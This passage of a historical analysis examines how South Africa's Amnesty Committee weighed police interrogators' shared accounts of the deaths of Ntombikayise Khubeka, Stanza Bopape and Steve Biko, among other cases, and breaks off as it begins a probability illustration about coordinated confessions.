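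The constables' evidence about Simelane's death has a similar limit, because neither of them claimed to have seen her die. They were well placed to describe her torture, which they had seen and taken part in, and Thwala's evidence supports them on her refusal to cooperate. But in Veyi's account of the car boot, Coetzee had Simelane in his custody and both constables were left behind. Veyi could cite only Mothiba for what happened next.

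## Shared accounts of unintended death: Khubeka, Bopape and Biko

In the PEBCO and Simelane cases, black members of the police team contradicted their officers about how the police had treated the prisoners. The Amnesty Committee had much less testimony of this kind about the deaths of Steve Biko in 1977, Ntombikayise Khubeka in 1987 and Stanza Bopape in 1988. In all three cases, its main witnesses to the fatal interrogation were the interrogators, who said nobody had meant to kill.

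Policemen who all describe a death as unintended don't have to admit to murder, identify who struck the fatal blow or implicate a superior. Their account is also almost as easy to keep consistent as a flat denial, because they need to remember little more than that the prisoner fell. But interrogators who torture people do sometimes kill them by accident, so the Committee could not reject the claim just because it was convenient.

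### Khubeka's death at the shooting range

Khubeka coordinated MK's activities in KwaMashu, a township north of Durban. In April or May 1987, Vlakplaas was working with the Terrorist Section of the Durban Security Branch, which Andy Taylor commanded. Simon Radebe of Vlakplaas handled two askaris, Xola Frank Mbane and Nicholas Dube, who won Khubeka's confidence by posing as returned exiles. The police seized her at Battery Beach in Durban, blindfolded her and drove her to an abandoned shooting range at Winklespruit, south of the city.

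The Truth and Reconciliation Commission (2001) set out the interrogators' account in decision AC/2001/124. Captain Hendrik Botha, who ran the section's intelligence work, said that Taylor struck Khubeka ten to fifteen times with a sjambok, a heavy whip, during fifteen to twenty minutes of questioning. Botha did not consider this a severe assault and said it was meant to show her how serious the situation was. According to the interrogators, she then gasped, grabbed at her chest, fell over and lay still within seconds. They put water on her but found no pulse or breath.

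None of the applicants had reported an assault in his written application, and Taylor had denied in his that there was one. Taylor died before the hearing, so he could not respond when the others described the whipping and attributed every blow to him.

Mbane had not applied for amnesty for this incident, but he testified because the applicants had implicated him. He disputed the applicants' version on several points, including the nature of the assaults. The panel did not set out his evidence in detail because it thought the differences mattered little. He was less well placed to know what happened during the interrogation than the constables in the Simelane case, because he, Dube and Radebe had stayed outside.

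The applicants had trouble explaining what they did with the body. Botha and Sam du Preez said they wanted someone to find it near Khubeka's home, since she had died naturally and a post-mortem would show no foul play. The panel thought this improbable, because the whip must have left marks. Lawrence Wasserman, who drove with Du Preez to dump the body, said they left it near the Bhambayi informal settlement because the area was "war-torn" and injuries would attract little attention there. The panel went to Bhambayi with the two men, who could identify the place only roughly, but it was at least five kilometres in a straight line from Khubeka's home.

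Khubeka's family did not know she was dead. Botha later heard a rumour that she had left for Mozambique to escape the Security Branch, and he did not correct it.

### The bullet from the pauper's grave

The Commission's investigators traced a body to a pauper's grave at Charlottedale Cemetery in Stanger, north of Durban. It had been found months after Khubeka's death and buried without being identified. A Dr Aiyer exhumed the remains, and Dr Naidoo of the police's medico-legal laboratory examined them. He concluded that they belonged to a woman under 40, between 1.35 and 1.42 metres tall, who had probably died of a gunshot wound to the head. A ballistics expert identified a piece of metal that fell from the skull as a spent 7.65 mm bullet. An earlier account by the Truth and Reconciliation Commission places the wound at the back of the head.

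The bullet mattered only if the skull was Khubeka's. The scientists extracted DNA from the bones and teeth, but it was too degraded to use, so they sent the skull to Professor Venezis, a specialist in forensic medicine at the University of Glasgow, for video superimposition. An examiner using this technique scans the skull and photographs of the missing person, adjusts the images to the same size and angle, lays one over the other and checks whether the facial landmarks line up. Venezis reported an excellent match and thought it "highly likely" that the skull was hers. He would not call the identification certain, because that would have required a feature unique to her that also appeared on the skull.

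The applicants disputed almost every step. They said that the grave might have held other remains, that the investigators should have exhumed two other bodies, that the superimposition was flawed and that the clothes supposedly found with the bones would not have fitted her. They also asked for a second examination of the skull by the police forensic laboratory in Pretoria. Sergeant Briers of that laboratory compared the skull with two photographs and reported that "no contradictions were found". The applicants did not challenge his conclusion.

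Briers's report was damaging because the applicants had asked for it and he worked for the police. However, he used the same technique as Venezis, with essentially the same photographs and landmarks, so his work could expose a mistake by Venezis but not a weakness in the method.

Evidence besides the photographs also supported the identification. The two bodies that the applicants wanted exhumed had come from south of KwaMashu, while the remains from Charlottedale had come from the north, where Du Preez and Wasserman said they had left Khubeka. The bones and clothes were mixed together inside one plastic covering. A neighbour thought that the clothes resembled Khubeka's, and a dressmaker measured them against other garments said to be hers and concluded that one person could have worn them all. Her age did not match exactly, since the Commission's summary of the case, *KHUBEKA, Ntombikayise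 Priscilla*, gives it as 41, slightly above Naidoo's estimate. Any one of these points might have been a coincidence, but it is hard to believe that they all were.

The applicants then argued that nobody had fired a shot, because Mbane had not heard one. They were relying on a witness whose account of the assaults they disputed. The panel replied that Mbane could have heard nothing for many reasons, and that even if the killer had used a silencer, anyone who was in the room or saw the body must have known about the wound. If Khubeka had died naturally and someone had then shot her body, the applicants would still have concealed the shooting.

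Naidoo also testified that a heart attack in an African woman in Khubeka's situation would be extremely rare. This was weaker evidence, since rare deaths occur. The panel relied more on the applicants' history. They had killed captives who refused to change sides in almost all the similar cases before the Committee, and Khubeka knew by then that the askaris had betrayed her.

It is less clear why men who had admitted deliberate killings in other cases would deny killing Khubeka deliberately. They had an accepted explanation for such killings. According to evidence at a Durban hearing of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, applicants in several exhumation cases had said that they killed people they knew no court would convict. That explanation may have been harder to use for Khubeka. Her family's lawyer, Wills, questioned whether the men still had a political motive once she had begun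 to cooperate. The panel called his argument cogent but did not rule on it.

The panel refused amnesty to Botha, Du Preez, Wasserman and Casper van der Westhuizen. It granted Radebe amnesty for the abduction. Adrian Baker, the senior Vlakplaas officer present, received amnesty only for defeating the ends of justice by failing to report the death and the disposal of the body. Baker had occasionally looked in on the interrogation, but he said he was away fetching provisions when Khubeka died and that the others told him it was a heart attack. Du Preez had gone on the same errand, but he had loaded the body into a car, so he must have seen the wound.

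### Bopape and the staged escape

Stanza Bopape was the 27-year-old general secretary of the civic association in Mamelodi, a township near Pretoria. On 9 June 1988 the police arrested him and his flatmate, Bheki Nkosi, in Johannesburg. Captain Kleynhans of the West Rand division had told his Johannesburg colleagues that Bopape might belong to the "Maponya Group", ANC activists whom the police suspected of several bombings. Kleynhans had also been involved in the Japie Maponya case.

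Ten policemen later applied for amnesty. Five had been present when Bopape died, and the Truth and Reconciliation Commission recorded their account in its decision. On Sunday 12 June they questioned him for about two hours on the tenth floor of John Vorster Square, the Security Branch's Johannesburg headquarters. They said they used no violence at first. When he would not cooperate, Major Adriaan van Niekerk and three others decided to give him electric shocks. Their office had no machine, so they telephoned Johann du Preez, an off-duty sergeant, who fetched one from the branch office in Sandton.

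The machine was an old telephone dynamo with a crank and electrical cords. Du Preez wrapped damp cloth around the ends of the cords to prevent burns. The men tied Bopape to a chair without his shirt and shoes, and one of them moved the cords over his chest while Du Preez turned the crank two or three times. They repeated this three or four times within a few minutes. Bopape then slumped forward, and Du Preez could not revive him.

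Van Niekerk went to see his divisional commander, Gerrit Erasmus, at home. Erasmus then drove to Pretoria to consult General van der Merwe, the head of the Security Branch. The anniversary of the 1976 Soweto uprising was four days away, and the two men feared that news of a death in custody would damage the government and set off unrest. They decided to get rid of the body and pretend that Bopape had escaped.

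Erasmus telephoned Brigadier Schalk Visser, the commander in the Eastern Transvaal, who agreed to help but said he did not want to know details. That evening the Johannesburg men drove the body, wrapped in plastic, to a meeting near Bronkhorstspruit. Visser told Captain Leon van Loggerenberg to dispose of it and left the method to him. Van Loggerenberg drove the body about 350 kilometres to a crocodile pool in the Komati River, near the Mozambican border. He told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission that he rolled it into the water, where it sank, and "did not stay to look".

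Around midnight, Lieutenant Charles Zeelie played Bopape in a staged escape. He put on the dead man's shoes to give the police dogs a scent and fastened leg irons to one ankle. The group stopped by a maize field near De Deur, south of Johannesburg, where Zeelie punctured a tyre with a knife. While two colleagues changed the wheel, he ran into the field, dragging the chain to leave a trail, and Van Niekerk fired into the air. Zeelie dropped the irons and left with Du Preez, who was waiting in a second car. The others reported the escape and returned with policemen who believed it was real. The next day they wrote a false report describing the escape step by step.

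By Monday, all five witnesses to Bopape's death had helped to create a detailed false account and most of the physical evidence for it. Their later agreement about the number of shocks deserved little weight, since they had already shown that they could coordinate a much more complicated story, though this does not prove that they lied again when they applied for amnesty.

### Why all ten received amnesty

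Bopape's family opposed the applications. According to the Mail & Guardian, they believed that the policemen were playing down their own role and the extent of the torture. They also wanted to know why none of the ten had mentioned Adriaan Vlok, the minister responsible for the police. Vlok had suggested that a witness had "positively identified" Bopape at the scene of a bombing at Ellis Park on 2 July 1988, nearly three weeks after he died. The applicants admitted that they had not told the minister the truth, so Vlok may have been repeating what the police told him. Even so, it would have been useful to know who had supplied the reported sighting.

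Nkosi was the only witness outside the group of applicants. He said Zeelie had punched Bopape during the arrest, and the panel believed him. He also said that on 10 June, while two other policemen were questioning Nkosi at John Vorster Square, he heard Bopape grunting in another room as if he were being hit. The applicants maintained that nobody had assaulted Bopape before the Sunday. Nkosi had not mentioned the grunts in a long affidavit he made in February 1989, and the panel was not impressed by his explanation that he remembered them only after signing it. A district surgeon examined Bopape on the afternoon of 10 June and prescribed medicine for a nasal problem, but the decision does not record whether he looked for injuries.

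The panel admitted to an "uneasy feeling" that the five interrogators might be protecting themselves. If the police commonly used shock machines without killing anyone, it was odd that a few shocks had killed Bopape, a young man of good physique. His death was harder to explain because Nkosi said he had survived torture with an electric shock device soon afterwards, by policemen he did not know.

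The panel said that only a post-mortem could have answered the question. It might have revealed broken bones, injuries from an earlier day or signs of a much longer session. It might instead have revealed a weak heart, which would have supported the applicants' account. Nobody could check whether the body had gone into the Komati River either. A man named Mokaleng said that the police had buried it near Rustenburg, but investigators dug where he pointed and found nothing. Other people claimed that it had gone down a disused mineshaft or that the police had blown it up.

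In 2000 the panel granted amnesty to all ten applicants. It decided that the interrogators' version was "not so inherently improbable" that it had to reject it as false. This was an easier test than the Act intended, because an account can be plausible enough to avoid rejection without convincing anyone that it is complete. The approach also let the men who had hidden the body benefit from its absence. Du Preez and Wasserman had left Khubeka's body on land, where a stranger could find it, but Van Loggerenberg put Bopape's in a pool full of crocodiles.

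The panel noted that the applicants corroborated one another and that Erasmus and Van der Merwe did not contradict each other about their conversation. But neither man had seen Bopape die. Of the ten applicants, only the five interrogators could say how many shocks he received, and each of them was responsible for the death. The other five could confirm what they were asked to do afterwards.

A later article in the Mail & Guardian accused the Bopape panel of using the evidence selectively. The panel's treatment of Zeelie supports the criticism. It rejected his account of the arrest but did not consider this enough to reject his account of the following days. The Maponya and PEBCO panels had been stricter with applicants when they disbelieved part of their story. The Bopape panel had less evidence, because Nkosi had only heard noises through a wall. It said that an earlier assault would not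 matter much even if it had probably happened. Yet injuries from 10 June might have explained why a few shocks killed Bopape two days later.

Admitting that they had tortured Bopape also helped the applicants show a political objective. They said they had given him shocks to get information about bombings, and the panel called the method "odious" but not disproportionate to that aim. The officers who applied for amnesty for Biko's death did not admit to torturing him for information, which is partly why their applications failed.

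### What Biko's interrogators changed and kept

Steve Biko founded and led the Black Consciousness Movement, which urged black South Africans to free themselves from dependence on whites. The police arrested him and a colleague, Peter Jones, near Grahamstown (now Makhanda) on 18 August 1977. He suffered a head injury in Security Branch custody in Port Elizabeth. On 11 September policemen drove him, naked and shackled, about 1,200 kilometres to a prison hospital in Pretoria, where he died the next day, aged 30.

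At the inquest that November, the Security Branch said that Biko had hit his head on a wall during a scuffle with his interrogators. The magistrate accepted this, and the attorney-general of the Eastern Cape declined to prosecute anyone.

Five of the interrogators applied for amnesty twenty years later: team commander Harold Snyman, Daniel Siebert, Jacobus Beneke, Rubin Marx and Gideon Nieuwoudt. Snyman and Nieuwoudt had since taken part in other murders by the Port Elizabeth branch. According to the National Prosecuting Authority's summary in The Herald's *Funding approved for Biko family inquest legal team* (2026), the officers admitted colluding and submitting false affidavits to the original investigation.

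The officers withdrew the affidavits but kept the central story. They said Biko sat down without permission, Siebert pulled him off the chair, and Biko shoved the chair at Siebert and tried to punch him. By their account, the officers then struggled to restrain Biko, and his head struck a wall. In his application, reproduced in part in James Madison University's *Excerpts from the SAPA Coverage of the Biko Amnesty Trials*, Nieuwoudt described "a full-scale fight" with blows on both sides and said he had hit Biko across the back several times with a piece of hosepipe. Siebert admitted that he had ordered the others to chain Biko and that nobody had fetched a doctor at once. He told the Committee that his application for amnesty for assault referred to the chaining and the delay.

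These admissions made the officers look worse but did not make any of them responsible for the fatal injury. Siebert said he could not tell who had caused it and that it might have been any of his colleagues.

Extracts from the ruling in James Madison University's *Amnesty Decisions* show that the four officers whom the Committee heard together contradicted one another and themselves. Snyman said he had been in the room throughout but had never seen a hosepipe. Beneke had written that Biko was aggressive and contemptuous while the others questioned him, but at the hearing he said he had only inferred this from Siebert's agitation. He claimed there was one hosepipe, which a colleague used to siphon fuel for a police vehicle, but he could not explain why it was in the interrogation room that day. Jones had testified that there were two, named "Green Power" and "Black Power". Marx remembered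 Biko from an earlier meeting as quiet and courteous, and criticised Siebert for creating a bad atmosphere.

Marx also said that at 75 he did not need amnesty and had applied only because Nieuwoudt told him to. This is unusually direct evidence that one member of a group had recruited another. It does not show that Nieuwoudt told him what to say, and Marx's praise of Biko did little to help the rest of the group.

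The Committee refused Nieuwoudt's application in December 1998 and the other four in February 1999. It said the officers' own version was enough to decide the case, because if they had only been restraining a violent prisoner, they had neither pursued a political objective nor committed an offence that required amnesty. It also found their version of the injury so improbable and contradictory that it had to be false. The Committee thought it more likely that the officers had attacked Biko out of spite, because he had taken a chair without permission and would not cooperate. According to The Irish Times' *Amnesty refused in Biko case*, the Committee concluded that the four had "clearly conspired to conceal the truth". In its announcement, *TRC AMNESTY DECISION ON DEATH OF STEVE BIKO* (1999), the Commission added that the killing was wholly disproportionate to the aim of getting information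 or a confession.

Strangely, the officers kept to an account that could not earn them amnesty. It may have been true in outline, and they may have lied in 1977 only about the details. The contradictions are partly what one would expect from five men remembering a fight after twenty years. But the inquest had also accepted the account and the attorney-general had refused to prosecute, so it was still the safest story to tell at a trial if the amnesty application failed. An officer who admitted to a deliberate beating would have given up that defence without knowing whether the Committee would accept his political motive. He would also have had to say which of his colleagues had done what.

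Bopape's interrogators had originally said that he escaped, so they could not confess to killing him without replacing the whole story. Biko's interrogators could revise theirs. They could add punches and a hosepipe to the scuffle, admit that they had signed false affidavits, and still say that it ended with Biko's head hitting a wall. A cover story that is, or may be, partly true is probably harder to abandon than one that is entirely false.

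### The reopened inquest

Prosecutors reopened the Biko inquest in September 2025, and the court began hearing evidence in August 2026. By then only Siebert and Beneke were still alive. The investigator, Sergeant Fundiswa Dingiswayo, testified that some dockets had missing pages and others seemed to "stop in the middle of nowhere" (Daily Maverick, *Biko inquest investigator tells of missing records, incomplete dockets*, 2026). She had recovered some of the missing records from a university archive and taken an affidavit from Gabriel Ndlovu, a former detainee who had worked in the Pretoria prison hospital and who died in April 2026. Ndlovu said that Biko arrived with a bruised face and could not speak.

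The most important new evidence came from Dr Shakeera Holland, a forensic pathologist who reviewed the report of the autopsy done the day after Biko died. According to Daily Maverick's *Biko’s injuries point to repeated, brutal assaults over days, inquest hears* (2026), she found that he had suffered some injuries hours before he died and others several days before. She identified parallel marks typical of blows from a rod, and agreed that a hosepipe could have caused them. She concluded that repeated trauma to the head had killed him.

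Holland was working from another doctor's description of a body she had never seen. But if she is right about the ages of the injuries, the fight of 6 September cannot account for all of them, because an injury a few hours old on 12 September must have happened after the fight. The fight may still have taken place, but her evidence contradicts the claim that it alone explains Biko's condition, which is the part of their story that the officers kept in 1997. A pathologist had recorded the injuries in 1977, so this evidence, unlike the bullet in the Khubeka case, did not require an exhumation.

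Another witness, the retired brigadier Livuhwani Netswera, offered a different explanation for the later injuries. He said a former prisoner had told him in 1996 that someone assaulted Biko in a cell in Pretoria, but he had never taken an affidavit from the man. The family's lawyer pointed out that, on Ndlovu's evidence, Biko was already bruised and speechless when he arrived. The main assault therefore probably did not take place in Pretoria, although there could have been a further one there.

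On 4 September, Siebert, now 80, repeated the story of the chair, the struggle and the wall in an affidavit that his lawyer read out. Daily Maverick's *Apartheid police captain recalls ‘wrestling’ Biko during interrogation* (2026) reported that he called his memory "extremely vague" and had no independent recollection of his amnesty evidence, but stood by what he had told the inquest in 1977. The officers had later admitted preparing false affidavits for that inquest. Siebert could no longer say whether the blow against the wall had caused the fatal injury, or whether it was the only time anyone had assaulted Biko. He said that any other assault had not happened in his presence.

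His vagueness may be genuine after 49 years. It also protected him, because Holland had already testified that the injuries came from more than one incident. He could not firmly attribute them all to the scuffle without contradicting her, or admit knowing of another assault without contradicting his own earlier account.

When Siebert returned to the witness stand, the evidence leader, Devandra Govender, told him that his accounts in 1977, before the Truth and Reconciliation Commission and at the new inquest did not match. SABC News' *Apartheid-era security captain denies injuring Biko during detention* reported that Govender also suggested there had been no scuffle and that Siebert's team had severely assaulted Biko before 6 September. Siebert denied this completely.

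The lawyers had little time to compare the three accounts. According to The Herald's *Judge faces challenge as Biko inquest continues amid dispute* (2026), Siebert's and Beneke's affidavits arrived in Afrikaans shortly before Siebert was due to testify, and even the prosecutors asked for time to compare them with the older record. Biko's family had already asked the inquest judge, Isaac Madondo, for a postponement to translate and read the documents. He refused, warning that witnesses might die or forget. The family went to the high court, and on 9 September Judge Jannie Eksteen halted the inquest indefinitely.

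In Daily Maverick's *Biko family welcomes indefinite inquest postponement ‘with heavy hearts’* (2026), Biko's son Nkosinathi said the surviving officers were now giving a "third version". The family wants the court to recall Siebert and to keep his September testimony on record, so that their lawyers can question him about all three versions.

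## What held the shared accounts together and what broke them

Biko's interrogators failed to get amnesty and Bopape's succeeded, although both groups described an unintended death that no outsider had seen. The table compares these two accounts with nine others.

| Case | Who shared the account | Channel | Probable omission | What contradicted it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosatu House | Vlok, Van der Merwe, Schoon | One advocate; Vlok testified first | Perhaps an order from Botha | De Kock | Amnesty for all |
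| Maponya | De Kock, Pienaar | Unclear | Pienaar's part in the journey | Three of De Kock's men | No amnesty for De Kock |
| Nelspruit | Most of the ten applicants | Van Zyl's information; shared lawyers | The victims were ordinary robbers | Gevers; the applicants' earlier statements | No amnesty |
| Cradock Four | Six Port Elizabeth officers | Same branch | The 1984 plan; why the passengers died | Van Jaarsveld of headquarters | No amnesty for the six |
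| Motherwell | Nieuwoudt, Van Rensburg | Same operation | The victims' threats to expose the branch | De Kock | No amnesty for either |
| PEBCO Three | Van Zyl, Nieuwoudt, Lotz, Du Plessis | Same branch | Torture | Mogoai and Koole of Vlakplaas | No amnesty for the four |
| Simelane | Coetzee, Pretorius, Mong | Same unit; one advocate | Weeks of torture; probably her death | Two constables; an MK officer | Amnesty for the abduction only |
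| Khubeka | Botha, Du Preez, Wasserman, Van der Westhuizen | Same section | The fatal shot | A bullet in the skull | No amnesty for the four |
| Bopape | Five interrogators | The escape they staged together | Perhaps earlier assaults | His flatmate, who heard grunts | Amnesty for all |
| Biko | Five interrogators | Joint false affidavits in 1977 | A deliberate beating | Their own contradictions | No amnesty |
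| Alldays | Far Northern Transvaal policemen | False inquest evidence | They never meant to arrest the six victims | A participant's statement | Amnesty for five of fourteen |

### Who or what contradicted the applicants

Shared accounts most often broke when subordinates contradicted them. Subordinates disputed De Kock's account of the journey with Maponya, Coetzee's account of Simelane's torture and, in the PEBCO case, the Port Elizabeth officers' account of Post Chalmers. Testimony from policemen in other units was decisive in two cases, Cradock and Motherwell, or three if PEBCO is also counted here because Mogoai and Koole came from Vlakplaas. Physical evidence was decisive only in the Khubeka case. No document or evidence from a victim's relative was decisive alone in any of the eleven cases. With so few cases, reclassifying one or two could change this order.

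Subordinates and men from other units had often seen part of what happened, and they did not need to tell the same story as the officers. De Kock again contradicted other police in the case of Jabulani Msibi, an ANC intelligence operative whom the police abducted from Swaziland. The Eastern Transvaal division claimed that Msibi had become an informer, much as Coetzee claimed about Simelane. According to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, De Kock denied this at the hearing and told Msibi's family that Msibi had stayed loyal to the ANC. Msibi was killed shortly after his release, in circumstances that remain unknown.

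Relatives had seldom witnessed anything, but they could insist on an inquiry and instruct lawyers to oppose an application. Documents mattered mostly when a lawyer could confront a witness with something he had said or signed earlier. The police had destroyed most of the records that might have contradicted a whole group's account.

Physical evidence ranks low among the things that broke the shared accounts because it was scarce. The Commission counted 44 acts of mutilating or destroying a body in the security forces' applications, and said the purpose was to hide the killing. When investigators found a body, it could settle a question that witnesses had left open. Khubeka's interrogators disagreed about how long they had questioned her. Botha said fifteen to twenty minutes, and Van der Westhuizen's evidence suggested an hour. Mbane, who was waiting outside, said it lasted about two hours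 and that he had heard "screams of pain". The panel did not have to choose between these versions, because none of them explained the bullet found with her body.

Bopape's interrogators, who faced neither a body nor another eyewitness, were in the safest position.

### Disputes over facts and disputes over orders

Most of the accounts that broke did so over facts that other people might have seen or heard, such as whether policemen had tortured a prisoner or who had been in the car. A dispute over who had given an order usually depended on two men's memories of a private conversation, and the Committee seldom resolved it. It left the question open in the Cosatu House and Mxenge cases. In the Maponya case it accepted De Kock's version but still refused him amnesty. The main exception was Van der Merwe's application for the Lesotho raid, which failed largely because he kept changing his account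 of who had approved it.

The Committee could often leave these questions open because a junior policeman only had to show that he had reason to believe he was acting with authority. Lying about an order was therefore safer than lying about other facts.

The murder of Sergeant David Mothasi and his wife, Busisiwe, shows how little evidence the Committee had in such a dispute. Members of the Northern Transvaal division's covert unit killed the couple at home in November 1987. As the Truth and Reconciliation Commission recounts, the applicants said that they had been told to kill only the sergeant and that Joe Mamasela, who was outside the amnesty process, had killed Mrs Mothasi without authority. Mamasela told the Commission in private that the order covered the couple and their five-year-old son, and that he had disobeyed it by sparing the boy. Each account favoured whoever gave it, and only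 someone who had heard the order could say which was true.

### How the Commission checked the accounts

The Commission's investigators usually started from the application. An evidence analyst requested an investigation, and a coordinator in Cape Town read the application and passed it to the right regional office. An investigator there wrote a report, which had to satisfy the evidence leader before anyone organised a hearing. According to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, the coordinator also looked for links between applications and for patterns that the regional offices would have missed. This was a sensible defence against groups that shared a story, but it could not reveal a fact that every participant had left out of their application.

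The Commission also had few people for this work. As it wound down, it moved 24 investigators to the Amnesty Committee, but six of them had to return to unfinished human rights inquiries. According to Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch's *Truth and Justice* (2003), the Committee decided at least 1,000 cases after public hearings.

Section 29 of the Act allowed the Commission to question people in private and compel them to answer even if their answers incriminated them. A former investigator wrote in Toward Freedom that there were almost 100 of these inquiries. Several concerned the Guguletu Seven, young men whom the police shot dead in Cape Town in March 1986 after infiltrators from Vlakplaas had armed and trained them. Thapelo Mbelo of Vlakplaas admitted in a private session that the order had been to kill the group. He then asked for amnesty and had the transcript attached to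 his application.

His colleague Riaan Bellingan at first called the shooting a legitimate anti-terrorist operation. He backed away from this claim after investigators confronted him with coded letters, some of which he had signed, and he later applied for amnesty too. At the amnesty hearing the applicants still disagreed about whether the plan had been to arrest the seven or to kill them, but the Committee granted amnesty to two Vlakplaas men.

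Witnesses also learned from private questioning how much the investigators knew. The Commission gave each witness a file of the relevant documents, which was fair, but a witness could then admit what was in the file and nothing more. Frans Labuschagne of the Eastern Transvaal division had applied for amnesty for three matters. According to the former investigator, Labuschagne expanded his application after the questioning to include everything on his subpoena. The Committee rejected this late amendment.

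Brigadier Schoon admitted little in his session. He denied knowing that Vlakplaas had played any part in the murders of Mxenge, Ndondo and the Cradock Four. The former investigator thought Schoon did not believe the Commission had enough evidence against him. His denial about the Cradock Four may have been true, since the amnesty hearing did not show that Vlakplaas took part in those murders.

Public cross-examination was best at breaking shared accounts when a lawyer's client would suffer if the Committee believed the witness, as in the Simelane case. It was weaker at Nelspruit, where all the applicants needed to show the same political motive. A family's lawyer could ask hostile questions, but the lawyer for Bopape's relatives had no useful witness who had been in the interrogation room.

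### Applicants who corroborated one another

Anthea Jeffery thought the Commission had relied on applicants too readily. She cited, for example, statements about home-made shotguns that policemen had supposedly produced for Inkatha. The statements supported one another, but Jeffery could not tell whether anyone had confirmed them except other applicants "who might also have had reason to falsify their evidence". She also pointed out that the Committee had heard and granted only 102 of the 7,127 amnesty applications by the time the Commission compiled its 1998 report. She doubted that even these 102 were all reliable.

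Her criticism is strongest where every applicant gains from the same claim, as Bopape's interrogators did from saying that the torture had been brief.

The best reply is that applicants often had conflicting interests. Mogoai admitted to assaults that his white colleagues denied, and De Kock gave a version of the Motherwell bombing that damaged his own application. A wish for amnesty does not explain why a witness would support an account that harms him. The Committee also later tested many of the statements that were untested when Jeffery wrote. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch opposed amnesty for gross human rights violations in principle, but they accepted that the process had led to factual discoveries and that it included extensive investigation and cross-examination "in some cases".

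Later evidence about the weapons only partly answers her. Gary Pollock, who had served in the Alexandra branch in Johannesburg and not at Vlakplaas, testified in 2000 that arming Inkatha was in line with Security Branch policy, and he admitted supplying weapons himself. But he was also applying for amnesty, and a policy from above helped his application as much as De Kock's.

### Outcomes by division

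The Truth and Reconciliation Commission published a table of amnesty results for each division of the Security Branch. The table counts instances rather than people, so an applicant can appear several times. It leaves out conditional, mixed and missing decisions.

| Division | Granted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Transvaal | 120 | 9 |
| Soweto | 76 | 4 |
| Port Natal | 52 | 4 |
| Eastern Transvaal | 38 | 1 |
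| Western Transvaal | 34 | 2 |
| Orange Free State | 11 | 18 |
| Eastern Cape | 10 | 18 |

The Committee granted about 93 per cent of the Port Natal requests in the table and 36 per cent of those from the Eastern Cape. All four Port Natal refusals came from the Khubeka case. If the investigators had not found her grave, the division might have had no refusals, even though its members would have been no more truthful. The higher grant rate therefore does not show that the Durban policemen were more honest.

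A group that successfully coordinates a false account gets amnesty, just as an honest group does. A false account probably succeeded in the Eastern Cape too. The division's eighteen refusals were for Biko's death, the PEBCO, Cradock and Motherwell murders, and the torture of an activist, Mkhuseli Jack. The refusals do not include the murders of Siphiwo Mthimkulu and Topsy Madaka, so the Committee seems to have granted amnesty for them. Years later, the excavation at Post Chalmers disproved much of what the applicants had said about disposing of the two men's bodies.

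The Eastern Cape officers may still have been less truthful than most. Several of them took part in more than one of the refused cases, and different panels disbelieved them. But those cases were famous, and the Committee heard witnesses who contradicted the officers. A single incident with many applicants can also produce many refusals.

The Alldays decision is just as hard to interpret. One of the men involved said in a statement that he had led the six MK members into the ambush with no intention of arresting them. The Attorney-General of the Transvaal then investigated, and his team told several policemen that they might face murder charges. Fourteen men applied for amnesty, and the Committee granted it to five. The Commission does not give the Committee's reasons, so the other nine may have hidden something, or they may have told the truth about an act that did not qualify.

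The second possibility was a real one, as De Kock's refusal in the Motherwell case had shown.

### Mfalapitsa and the COSAS Four

Ephraim Mfalapitsa, the askari who said that the police had not let him leave the conflict, also told the truth although it did him some harm. In 1982 Zandisile Musi, the younger brother of two men Mfalapitsa had served with in MK, asked him for help. Musi and three friends belonged to the Congress of South African Students (COSAS) and believed that Mfalapitsa was still a guerrilla. On 15 February he took them to a disused mine near Krugersdorp for what they thought was military training and left them in a building full of explosives. The blast killed Eustice Madikela, Ntshingo Mataboge and Fanyana Nhlapo and badly injured Musi.

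Mfalapitsa and his commander, Jan Coetzee, disagreed about how the plot began. Coetzee said the young men already intended to kill a security policeman named Nkosi, and that he had told Mfalapitsa to talk them out of it. Mfalapitsa said they had only wanted to leave the country for training. On Coetzee's instructions, he persuaded them to stay, asked whether they had any targets and offered to train them himself.

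In the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *Decision* (2001), the panel accepted Mfalapitsa's version. He was the only applicant who had spoken to Musi before the explosion, and Musi confirmed that the group had wanted to go abroad. Coetzee's lawyer had tried to reconcile the two versions rather than seriously attack Mfalapitsa's evidence.

Mfalapitsa weakened his own case by contradicting Coetzee. If the four had come to him with a plan to kill a policeman, the applicants could have argued that they were preventing a murder. In his account, the police had encouraged four untrained and unarmed youths to become a threat and then killed them for it. A majority of the panel refused amnesty to all five applicants, finding the killings "wholly disproportionate" because the police could have watched, arrested or detained the group. De Jager dissented.

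Panels did not apply this reasoning consistently. In 1989 the Soweto division supplied weapons to three activists, arranged for askaris to train them and then killed them. The divisional commander, Nienaber, admitted that the police had created "a monster". The Committee criticised the practice but granted amnesty. One difference is that the Soweto police believed the group was already involved in attacks on policemen's homes. But Mfalapitsa's confession might have succeeded before the Soweto panel.

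More than twenty years later, when he was facing trial for the murders, Mfalapitsa asked the High Court to set aside the refusal of amnesty. In *Mfalapitsa v Minister of Justice and Correctional Services and Others*, Judge Wilson (2024) acknowledged that Mfalapitsa had "frankly admitted" his role but dismissed the application. He held that Mfalapitsa could not rely on the order to kill, because he had been his commanders' only source of information about the four and had helped to provoke the order. In April 2025, the court also dismissed objections by Mfalapitsa and Christiaan Rorich, the explosives expert, to charges of murder and apartheid as crimes against humanity, according to the National Prosecuting Authority's *The High Court Reaffirms Rule of Law on Crimes Against Humanity* (2025).

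Mfalapitsa's frankness had limits. He told the Committee that Musi had named targets. Musi denied this, and the panel assumed in Mfalapitsa's favour that it was true without deciding the point. Mfalapitsa also said he had not known Musi belonged to COSAS. The panel believed him and counted his ignorance against the applicants, since they had killed people whose politics they knew nothing about. In the High Court he said he had known all along. Wilson did not decide which statement was true, because neither would have changed the result. If the later statement was true, Mfalapitsa had misled the panel.

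## Testing the completeness of joint confessions

Because Zandisile Musi survived the explosion at the mine, the panel could compare Mfalapitsa's account with a victim's. Panels often had no such witness. All five of Stanza Bopape's interrogators denied that anyone had hurt him before the Sunday he died, and almost nobody else could have known whether that was true. Five matching denials are stronger evidence than one only if the five men did not coordinate, and a short calculation shows how much this matters.

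### Five confessions with the same gap

Suppose five policemen confess to the same killing. Before reading the confessions, a panel thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the group is hiding a material fact. If there is such a fact, each man has a 40 per cent chance of revealing it, through conscience, carelessness or pressure. None of the five confessions mentions such a fact. These figures are invented for illustration.

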